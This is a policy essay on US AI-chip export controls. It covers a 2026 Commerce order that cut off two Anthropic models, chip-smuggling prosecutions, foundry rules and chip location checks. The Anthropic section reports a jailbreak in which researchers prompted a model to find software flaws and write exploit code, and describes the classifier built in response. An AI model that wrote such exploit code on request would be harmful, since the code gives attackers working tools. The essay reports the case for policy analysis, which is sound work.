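### Bills in Congress

In 2025, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have required sellers to offer AI chips to American companies before shipping them to China. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and Congress dropped it from that year's defense act, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The January rule has the same goal but is weaker, because it lets the seller certify that no American customer has to wait.

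Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, then sponsored the AI OVERWATCH Act. His committee approved it 42 to 2 in January 2026, although the White House AI adviser, David Sacks, opposed it. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) describes two performance thresholds in the bill. Sellers would need a license for chips above the lower threshold, and Congress could block the license by joint resolution. The bill would ban sales of chips above the higher threshold to China and other countries of concern.

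The ban would probably matter more than the review. A president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would usually need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to stop a sale the president wanted. Congress has the same power over arms sales and has never used it to block one.

Support grew in November, after the committee published the license records. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the revised bill would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Eastland's December 4 report instead describes a ban of at least 18 months on Blackwell-class chips, which would not cover the H200 because it is a generation older.

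By then, all the congressional leaders whose consent the bill needed had agreed to attach it to the annual defense act. Congress still has to pass that act, which it has done every year for half a century. Trump would then have to sign it, and he has repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips.

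## The June 2026 order on two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used an is-informed letter, as the government had done with Nvidia's H20, to control access to Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The letter required a license before any foreign person could receive them. It covered the models by name and set no compute threshold or other technical measure.

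Anthropic had released both on June 9. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and was available to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

### From shutdown to withdrawal

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. Anthropic now needed a license to send either model "to any destination worldwide" or to provide it to a foreign person anywhere, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

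The order applied to foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and no reliable way to check its users' nationality. That night it shut off both models for everyone, including all its American customers.

On June 26 Lutnick dropped the license requirement for "certain trusted partners" using Mythos (Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). The exemption covered foreign employees of both the partners and Anthropic. It did not mention Fable, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick withdrew all the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access to both models the next day.

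Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first. This sequence makes sense because officials could approve Mythos's short list of users one by one, while anyone could sign up for Fable.

### The government's reasons

Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Bloomberg, which also saw the letter, reported that it did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

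Officials gave more detail outside the letter. In *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), one told Axios that another company had claimed to "jailbreak" Mythos, meaning to get around its safeguards. The official said the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success, and wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official accused the company of "recklessness".

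Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reports a different reason from a single unnamed source, that officials also suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos.

In July Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the decision was based on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). He would not say whether Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department, assesses models.

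### Anthropic's account

Anthropic said on the day of the order that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws.

Anthropic later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5.

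Anthropic still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The company promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government testing.

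Anthropic's technical claims are easier to check, since it named the models it compared, though it also chose and ran the tests. Other points remain unsettled:

- The official who spoke to Axios described a jailbreak of Mythos, while Anthropic describes one of Fable.
- Sacks said Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A person close to the company told Reuters that the administration made contact on June 12, the day of the letter, which would have left only hours for a fix.
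- The same person said the government had tested Fable and approved its release.

### Is using a model an export?

Suppose a developer in Toronto sends Fable a question and receives an answer. The model weights stay on Anthropic's servers. The letter covers this exchange only if the export regulations control the model and the exchange counts as exporting it.

The regulations control goods, software and "technology", which means information required to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Weights fit best under "technology", according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), an analysis for the legal site Lawfare. Lutnick's letter instead named whole models and did not identify any controlled item that the models were needed to develop, produce or use.

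The second condition is harder to meet. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls if the provider transferred no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. The bill would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

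The government relied on the "deemed export" rule to cover foreigners inside the United States. Under that rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons. If a French researcher on a work visa opens a controlled weights file in San Francisco, the company has probably exported technology to France. But if the same researcher asks Fable a question, the answer reveals neither the weights nor the source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release.

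In ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, Chris McGuire said the Biden administration exempted most of its controls on emerging technology from the deemed export rule because it feared hurting business in the United States. Lutnick's first letter had no such exemption, so it barred some people who might have fixed the jailbreak.

The government could argue that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation. The law review essay compares this with recovering source code from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes do that, but the deemed export rule still excludes object code.

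Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument. An answer that helps someone build a controlled hacking tool may itself count as technology, and the user clearly receives it. This would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify banning all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards could not block them. The legal case would then depend on how serious the jailbreak was, which the two sides disputed.

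### The authority behind the letter

One of the two powers Lutnick cited lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for finding such a risk. But a risk from Russian intelligence is a poor reason to require a license for a hospital in Toronto, and Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using such a finding to restrict every foreign person in the world.

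The other power comes from the 2018 export control act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power. In *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members from both parties asked whether the department had followed the act's interagency and public notice process. Kessler later said that there had been no interagency review and that is-informed letters did not require one. That may be right for the military intelligence power, but it does not settle what the act requires for emerging technologies.

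Legion, an American legal software company with Canadian developers, sued the US government on June 23, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that Legion dropped the case after the withdrawal. The suit therefore never tested Lutnick's authority.

### Allies and foreign customers

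The order treated a Canadian ministry the same as a Chinese one. A Chatham House commentary, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), calls the administration's approach volatile after repeated reversals and argues that it undercuts global AI safety and governance.

Businesses and government users in allied countries had no contractual remedy, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). The paper, by two British academics, argues that access to the best models is becoming part of national cyber defense, but that few countries can afford to train their own. It recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access, run models on domestic hardware and keep open-weight models as a fallback.

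That fallback is weaker, but the US government cannot switch it off. In July, British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models with their safeguards off. An order against one American company can therefore do little about foreign hackers, who can download a capable model from elsewhere.

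Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics expected customers to worry about future models from OpenAI and Google too, because the government could cut off access to them, not because the models were security risks (Axios, *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*, 2026). In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) sees a conflict with the administration's own program to export American AI. A foreign government has less reason to buy a complete American package if Washington can disable part of it at short notice.

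### Compared with a compute threshold

The 2025 framework had also tried to control frontier models, through entry 4E091 and its threshold of 10^26 training operations. The two approaches differ in these ways:

| | June 2026 letter | Threshold in the 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Within hours | Four months from publication to the compliance date |
| Notice | None | Developers could estimate the figure before training |
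| Models | Two named products | Any closed model above the threshold, with an exclusion tied to open-weight models |
| Allies | Same license requirement as for China | Exception for companies from 18 partners |
| Remote use | License required | No new restriction |
| Discretion | Commerce chose the company and the model | One threshold for all, with discretion over licenses |

The best argument for the letter is its speed. A jailbreak found after release does not change a model's training compute, so a compute threshold cannot address it. Nor can a threshold distinguish Fable from Mythos, which share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, adds that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that a frontier model is the kind of civilian and military capability they exist to govern. Anthropic's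 chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that month that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors find unacceptable risks.

But an order that names specific models doesn't restrict others with the same capability. Anthropic found the disputed capability in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models. If Anthropic's tests were sound, the order removed two useful models from the market and left the capability that had alarmed officials widely available.

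Anthropic and several other companies have since begun drafting a scale that rates jailbreak techniques on four measures: how much a technique adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would have scored low on the first measure. Officials deciding whether to pull a model would find such a scale more useful than a count of training operations, provided someone other than the developer does the scoring.

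Without a published standard, it was also hard to rule out that a grudge against Anthropic motivated the order. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labeled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026) reports that in August a judge called the label "unlawful retaliation". But a divided appeals court panel sided with the Pentagon in a parallel case, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. This does not prove that Commerce acted for the same reason. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce could have ended the speculation by publishing the threat, the steps needed to fix it and how likely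 other models were to share it.

The letter also affected other companies. The executive order of early June had set up a voluntary process for companies to show new models to the government before release. According to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the process. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reasonably questions how voluntary the process still is.

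Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a procedure for restricting models. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control under 0Y521, a holding category on the control list, once it identifies the technical features that concern it. Either approach would still allow an emergency letter that expires after a few weeks unless officials publish their reasons. Kessler said he expected more rules on frontier model releases, but told the committee he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

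## Resellers, shell companies and smuggled chips

Diversion is the movement of a lawfully exported chip to a buyer or country that no license covers. It usually happens after the first sale, yet the export rules depend heavily on what the buyer says at that sale. Anthropic could shut off two models in one evening because they ran on servers it controlled, but a chipmaker has no such control over a chip it has sold. The chip passes through several companies before anyone switches it on.

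### From the chip designer to the data center

Nvidia supplies chips to companies such as Dell and the American server maker Super Micro. These companies build the chips into servers, which they sell to data center operators directly or through intermediaries, according to Fortune (2025). An intermediary may be a distributor that buys in bulk or a reseller that finds the final customer.

Suppose a Malaysian data center ordered servers from Taiwan in early 2026, when BIS was not enforcing a license requirement for Malaysian buyers. Each company in the chain would have known something different:

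| Company | What it usually knows | What it cannot easily check |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Which server maker bought the chips | Where the finished servers go |
| Server maker | The buyer and address on the order | Whether the buyer will keep the servers |
| Distributor | Which reseller placed the order | Whether the reseller's customer exists |
| Reseller | Who pays and who collects the servers | Who owns the customer, if the owner hides |
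| Data center | Where the servers are and who uses them | Who is behind a customer's customer |

None of them had to send BIS a routine report on the order, and US export filings did not cover a shipment from Taiwan. Each company had to keep its sales records for five years and needed a license if it knew, or had reason to know, that the servers were going to China.

Nvidia has far more to lose from a violation than a one-person reseller, but only the reseller is likely to see the final delivery.

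Invoices are a poor guide to where the servers go. Yong reports in *Singapore case against three on AI chip fraud charges adjourned* that Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue in its latest fiscal year, but shipments there made up less than 2%. Much of the difference is innocent. Multinational companies use Singapore as a billing center, so investigators can't treat an order as suspicious just because the company that pays is in a different country from the servers.

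Volume limits have a similar weakness, because chips count toward a country's allocation when they enter and nobody subtracts the ones that later leave without a license.

### A dormant company in Texas

Hao Global, a company in Sugar Land, Texas, did no business for ten years after Alan Hao Hsu founded it in 2014. In October 2024 it began buying Nvidia H100s and H200s from a supplier in North Carolina. *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*, an article in Covering Katy News, describes a vacant office suite and a fake address. The first sale was worth $10.8 million.

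Hsu went to North Carolina in November 2024 to inspect the chips and then filed shipping papers that described them only as computer servers. The chips left for Singapore on November 25 and went on to Hong Kong without a license. The US attorney in Houston said Hao Global had virtually no assets and had received more than $50 million in wire transfers with ties to China, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025).

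Hsu and the company pleaded guilty in October 2025. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth of chips reached China, which is about 2,000 chips at $25,000 each, the price CSIS used for H100s. The $160 million figure usually given in news reports also includes chips that Hsu only tried to buy or export.

The supplier's check on its customer failed. Hsu had acknowledged in writing that the chips could not leave the country without a license, and the supplier apparently accepted this acknowledgment from a company with no history and no visible use for the chips. The 2025 framework's country caps would not have helped, because the sale was between two American companies and so needed no export license and did not count toward any country's allocation.

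Prosecutors brought related charges against two other men. EIN Presswire's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, a repost of the US attorney's announcement, describes allegations that buyers falsely said their chips were for customers in the United States or in countries where exports needed no license, and that workers in American warehouses then replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. Agents seized more than $30 million in equipment in that investigation.

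### Dummy servers in a warehouse

A much larger case became public in March 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* accuses a co-founder of an American server maker, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker of sending servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors do not name the server maker, which is widely believed to be Super Micro. It is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three men.

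According to the indictment, the Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be their final user. Many of the servers went from the United States to Taiwan and then to Southeast Asia, where a logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

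At about $300,000 per eight-chip H100 server, $510 million would buy 1,700 servers, or 13,600 chips. The full $2.5 billion would buy about 67,000 chips, a third more than the framework would have let a Tier 2 country license in three years. The actual numbers were probably lower because some of the servers held newer, more expensive chips.

Three checks failed to stop the shipments:

- The manufacturer required documents about the final user, and the defendants allegedly helped to falsify them.
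- When the manufacturer audited the buyer in August 2025, its staff were shown thousands of non-working replicas in place of servers that had already gone to China.
- The broker and an associate later set up some of the same replicas for an inspection by the Commerce Department.

The broker, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and the Taiwan manager is a fugitive. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the buyer was in Thailand and that the servers went to Alibaba, which denies receiving them.

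The company's compliance function apparently did not detect the scheme, according to a comment quoted in Fortune (2026). That is less surprising if prosecutors are right that a senior executive helped run it. BIS relies on sellers to question their customers, which works badly when an executive at the seller is helping the customer answer.

The framework's license requirement might have hindered the group more than an audit did, because BIS would have seen the orders before the servers shipped. The $510 million burst came just before the requirement was due to take effect on May 15, 2025, which may explain the hurry. BIS could still have believed the false documents, but it would have had a reason to visit when the real servers were supposed to arrive.

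### Singapore's fraud case

In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with deceiving server suppliers about who would receive their products. Malay Mail's *Nvidia chip scandal* (2025) values the case at $390 million. Two of the men allegedly misled Dell and Super Micro in 2024, and the third allegedly misled Super Micro in 2023.

Singapore does not enforce another country's unilateral export controls, so prosecutors charged the men with fraud. They have to prove that the men lied to the suppliers, but not that the servers reached China. That helps the prosecutors, because nobody has publicly established where the servers went. Singapore's home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, said their last known destination was Malaysia and that his government had "no visibility beyond our borders", according to CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*. Reuters later corrected its coverage to remove a statement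 that the chips had gone to China.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, bought large numbers of Nvidia chips and rented out computing capacity. In October 2025 the New York Times reported that the company had moved chips to Malaysia and Indonesia, where they appeared to serve customers in China remotely (Cherney, for Reuters). In a letter asking the Commerce Department to investigate, the Republican senator Tom Cotton called Megaspeed a spin-off of 7Road, a Chinese company that he said the government owns (Cotton, 2025).

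The accusation has two versions, which would have different legal consequences. Reuters reported that the chips stayed in Southeast Asia and Chinese customers used them remotely, which BIS had not clearly prohibited at the time. *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*, from Tom's Hardware, describes a claim that Megaspeed helped move about $2 billion of chips into China. That would have required a license, and no government has announced evidence that it happened.

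Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*, which relays a Deutsche Welle report, says Alibaba was Megaspeed's largest customer and had lent it money through subsidiaries. Nvidia said in December 2025 that its own review had found no diversion and that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders.

Officials have confirmed much less than the press has reported. The Commerce and Justice departments said in a joint statement in November 2026 that Commerce had opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its direct and indirect sales records in May 2025. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean officials visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) notes that the statement announces no charges.

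In February 2025, Singapore had begun its own inquiry into whether servers that Megaspeed and other companies had sent to Malaysia went somewhere else. The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* reports that police could not establish that Alice Huang had made false declarations about server purchases. They gave her a stern warning for playing down her role in the company and barred her from returning. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues.

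Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company that was spun off from a Chinese gaming firm in 2023, drew wide attention in October 2025, when the New York Times reported that it had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia chips. The report said US officials were investigating whether the company had helped Chinese firms evade export controls. Singapore police said they were also investigating Megaspeed. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that the chips had been diverted.

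The US and Singapore investigated the same company separately for months. Singapore learned of the US interest only on the day of the June 2025 visit. It then asked the US for help getting records from Super Micro, but its home affairs ministry says it received little, according to iTnews' *Singapore says US offered limited help in its probe*.

Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list that same month, but the New York Times reported that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving chips for another eight months. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, complained that Commerce had delayed restrictions despite repeated warnings, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. A supplier's ban on one company has little effect unless the supplier also checks that company's subsidiaries and the resellers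 who supply them.

### How many chips reach China

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a 2025 CNAS report, gives the best-known estimate of how many AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024. Its range runs from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. The range is so wide because the estimate relies largely on public reporting about smuggling and therefore requires a guess about how many shipments nobody discovered.

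The Financial Times used a narrower method, drawing on sales contracts, company filings and interviews. It reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China in the three months after the US government restricted the H20. At roughly $500,000 for a server with eight B200s, that is about 16,000 chips.

If the allegations in the Super Micro-linked indictment are correct, one group sent half of the Financial Times' $1 billion total in about three weeks, so that total was probably too low for the whole market. The low end of the CNAS range also looks doubtful, because if the group diverted only a third of its $2.5 billion in servers during 2024, that would be about 22,000 H100s.

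Court cases cannot provide an upper estimate of chip smuggling. By November 2026 American prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations over chips worth billions of dollars. That total covers only the groups the authorities found, and a reseller who quietly moves 500 chips a year may never be counted.

### Splitting one order among many companies

The 2025 framework's small-order exception, which allowed each buyer about 1,700 H100s a year, gave smugglers a reason to split their orders. To import 140,000 chips, CNAS's median estimate of the number smuggled, a group would have needed 83 companies that each used the full allowance. Registering those companies would cost little compared with the chips themselves, which would cost about $42 million per company.

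Sellers had to file a certificate with BIS for each buyer. An analyst could have exposed such a group by searching these certificates for buyers that shared an address, a director or a freight company, or for a new company that spent $42 million in its first month.

A buyer could hide its real owner from the certificate by using nominees, who hold shares on paper for somebody else. The certificate recorded only what the buyer declared, so to check it BIS would have had to compare it with company registers and bank records in other countries. By splitting orders, buyers could also avoid the advance notice that BIS required for shipments of about 200 chips. Nine shipments of 188 H100s would total 1,692 chips, almost the full allowance, without triggering a notice.

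BIS stopped enforcing the framework before this system produced any results, and the November 2026 rule removed the exception. Buyers now gain little by splitting orders in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, where most of them need a license for any quantity. A group can still set up its companies in a country without that requirement. BIS says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA (2026).

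Collecting the certificates was a good idea, and BIS could require them without setting any cap. The 1,700-chip limit was too generous if BIS had no staff to read the certificates.

### Front companies at the chip factory

A company that cannot buy finished chips may try to have its own design made abroad under another company's name. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a die made by TSMC in a Huawei AI chip, although US rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. Press reports traced the dies to orders from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denied any business with Huawei. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

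CSIS has estimated that Huawei obtained more than two million dies this way. Each Ascend 910C uses two dies, so that would be enough for about a million chips. If every chip worked, they would total 12.8 billion TPP, equal to roughly 810,000 H100s. Even if defects ruined half the chips, the orders would have given China more computing power than several years of server smuggling at the low end of the CNAS range.

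A chip factory, or foundry, cannot easily tell what it is making. A contract may forbid it to analyze a customer's design file, and even the file may not reveal the chip's performance (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2025). In 2023, BIS used a figure of 50 billion transistors in a warning to foundries, but it later concluded that a chip with fewer could still exceed the thresholds. It also concluded that another company could package several small dies into one powerful product.

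The January 2025 rule therefore reversed the burden of proof. If a foundry makes a logic chip with an advanced process, it must presume that the chip belongs in the upper band of entry 3A090. The presumption gave way in three situations:

1. BIS has approved the chip's designer, or the designer qualifies as "authorized".
2. The foundry packages the chip itself and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
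3. A packaging company on BIS's approved list confirms the same.

The H100 has 80 billion transistors, while a high-end phone processor of the time had about 20 billion. A foundry can count transistors far more easily than it can work out the TPP of a customer's chip, and it already knows which process it used.

BIS initially approved 33 designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Tesla, and about two dozen packaging companies. A designer based in Taiwan or certain partner countries could be authorized without this approval if it had no parent in Macau or a D:5 country and agreed to let the foundry report on it every quarter. The foundry had to consider, among other things, whether the customer seemed to be overpaying and whether the final destination was a freight company.

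Authorized status was meant to be temporary. Designers originally had until April 13, 2026 to apply for full approval. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the deadline to December 31 in its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), saying that it also needed more time to process applications. After that date, a designer that applies keeps its status for only 180 days. If BIS takes longer to decide, an honest company could lose its easiest route to a foundry.

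BIS also accidentally created a gap in the rule four months later, when it stopped enforcing the framework's worldwide license requirement, on which the rule relied. A foundry might still have to presume that it was making an AI chip, but for many destinations it no longer had to apply for a license as a result.

The November 2026 rule closes that gap. It requires a license for an upper-band chip made with an advanced process, whatever its destination, if the designer is neither approved nor authorized. It also removes the two transistor-count routes for designers from countries that need chip licenses, including the five added that month. The test applies to both the designer's location and its ultimate parent (National Law Review, 2026).

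A small company in Singapore that designs a 10-billion-transistor chip for cameras now generally needs BIS approval before a foundry can treat the chip as ordinary. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli designers, who cannot qualify as authorized. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports that the changes could also hurt Samsung's foundry and South Korean packaging companies.

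BIS had reason to distrust the transistor count, because someone can combine small dies after they leave the approved packager. But a camera chip is a poor building block for an AI processor, and a foundry could confirm that by looking at the design. BIS could have kept an exemption for chips far below 30 billion transistors. Instead, it has made foundries depend on how quickly it vets designers.

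### Inspectors and warning signs

In 2025, CNAS reported that a single BIS export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. One officer can visit only a small fraction of the data centers there and has to rely on the buyer to show where the chips are.

More inspectors would help, but the dummy servers show that BIS also needs better inspections, because anyone can copy a label. Inspectors could pick 20 servers at random, switch them on and ask Nvidia to confirm the chips' electronic identities, which would immediately expose a replica. They could also check electricity bills, since the 8,300 servers that $2.5 billion could buy would draw about 83 megawatts at 10 kilowatts each. A buyer can claim that its servers are in storage, as this one did, but that becomes hard to believe after a few months because AI chips lose value quickly.

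In May 2025, BIS published a list of warning signs that include customers with little public presence and data centers without enough power or cooling for the equipment ordered. These signs would have applied to Hao Global, whose office was empty, but would have been less useful against the buyer in the Super Micro-linked case, which had executives, warehouses and a friendly contact inside the manufacturer.

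BIS's 2026 guidance on the headquarters test has a similar limit. It confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need a license, which removed an excuse for sellers who knew who owned the buyer, but it does not help a seller whose customer conceals its parent company. In March 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice charged three people with using the names of Thai companies as the supposed buyers of servers bound for China. In that scheme, which allegedly began in May 2023, a seller who checked the buyer's headquarters would have found an address in Thailand.

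Prosecution deters some people, but it comes late. The Super Micro-linked group allegedly started in October 2023, and the charges came 29 months later. By then a buyer in China could have trained several generations of models on the first shipments.

Malaysia can collect information that the US government cannot. Since July 2025 it has required a permit to export or transship advanced American AI chips, and in November 2026 its trade minister said data centers would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Comparing these figures could reveal, for example, that a company imported 5,000 chips but uses only enough electricity for 500. Singapore has been willing to prosecute lies to suppliers and had charged four people and companies by July 2026. Both governments need American sales records to make full use of these powers, so the easiest improvement may be for US agencies to answer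 their requests.

### Asking the chip where it is

Location verification would let a seller or regulator check a chip without sending anyone. It works in three steps:

1. A trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key in its hardware and sends it back.
3. The computer measures the time this takes and calculates the greatest possible distance.

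The timing works like the ping test that BIS suggested to data center operators in the 2025 framework. The signature shows which chip responded, and a dummy server cannot respond at all. The owner can delay a response but cannot make the signal travel faster, so a chip in China cannot appear to be in Malaysia unless someone extracts its key.

The Chip Security Act, which Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require this kind of check on controlled chips within 180 days of becoming law. Sellers would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had moved to an unauthorized place or user. The bill has not become law.

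Nvidia argued in August 2025 that governments should not require backdoors or "kill switches" in chips, because hackers could use them too. This is a strong objection to a switch that disables a chip remotely, but a much weaker one to a signed reply to a timing test, which gives an outsider no control over the chip. Nvidia seems to accept the difference, since Reuters reported in December 2025 that the company had built optional software that could estimate a chip's location from communication delays.

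Nvidia's commercial worry, that tracking could put off foreign buyers, is more serious. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned the company to explain possible security risks in the H20, citing American proposals to track chips. Customers in India or the Gulf might also dislike equipment that reports to an American company. A regulator could reduce that concern by checking only which country a chip is in and letting the host government run the computers that send the test. Smugglers have no reason to install an optional version, so it will not catch many of them.

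A mandatory check would still miss a chip that its owner keeps offline, but BIS could send its one officer to sites where chips had stopped responding. That might have led to a visit to the dummy servers in May 2025 instead of December.

Location checks do not detect remote use. If Reuters' account of Megaspeed is right, the company's servers in Malaysia would have passed every location check while customers in China used them.

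## The November 2026 rule on remote access

Chinese companies could rent chips abroad because BIS had long held that renting out computing power is not an export. The customer sends in a program and data and gets results back, while the chip stays where it is. BIS advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was outside the export regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS first gave this advice more than 13 years before it controlled any chip for its use in AI.

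Chinese companies made good use of remote access. In January 2025 Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. He attributed to ByteDance and other Chinese companies much of the roughly three gigawatts of data center capacity that Malaysia had been adding over a few years. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly appeared among the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips. Paul Triolo of the consultancy Albright Stonebridge explains in Pak's radio report *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (2026) that local companies bought the chips legally and rented them to Chinese customers. He thinks Chinese developers at the cutting edge needed this access because older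 Nvidia chips and Chinese-made ones were not enough.

ByteDance expected to lease 628 MW of electrical capacity in Malaysia by 2027. That could power about 500,000 H100s, at 10 kilowatts per eight-chip server and ignoring cooling. Those chips would provide nearly 30% of the computing power that the Institute for Progress expected all of China to have at the end of 2026. However, ByteDance might have used part of the capacity for other equipment.

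### Earlier attempts to close the gap

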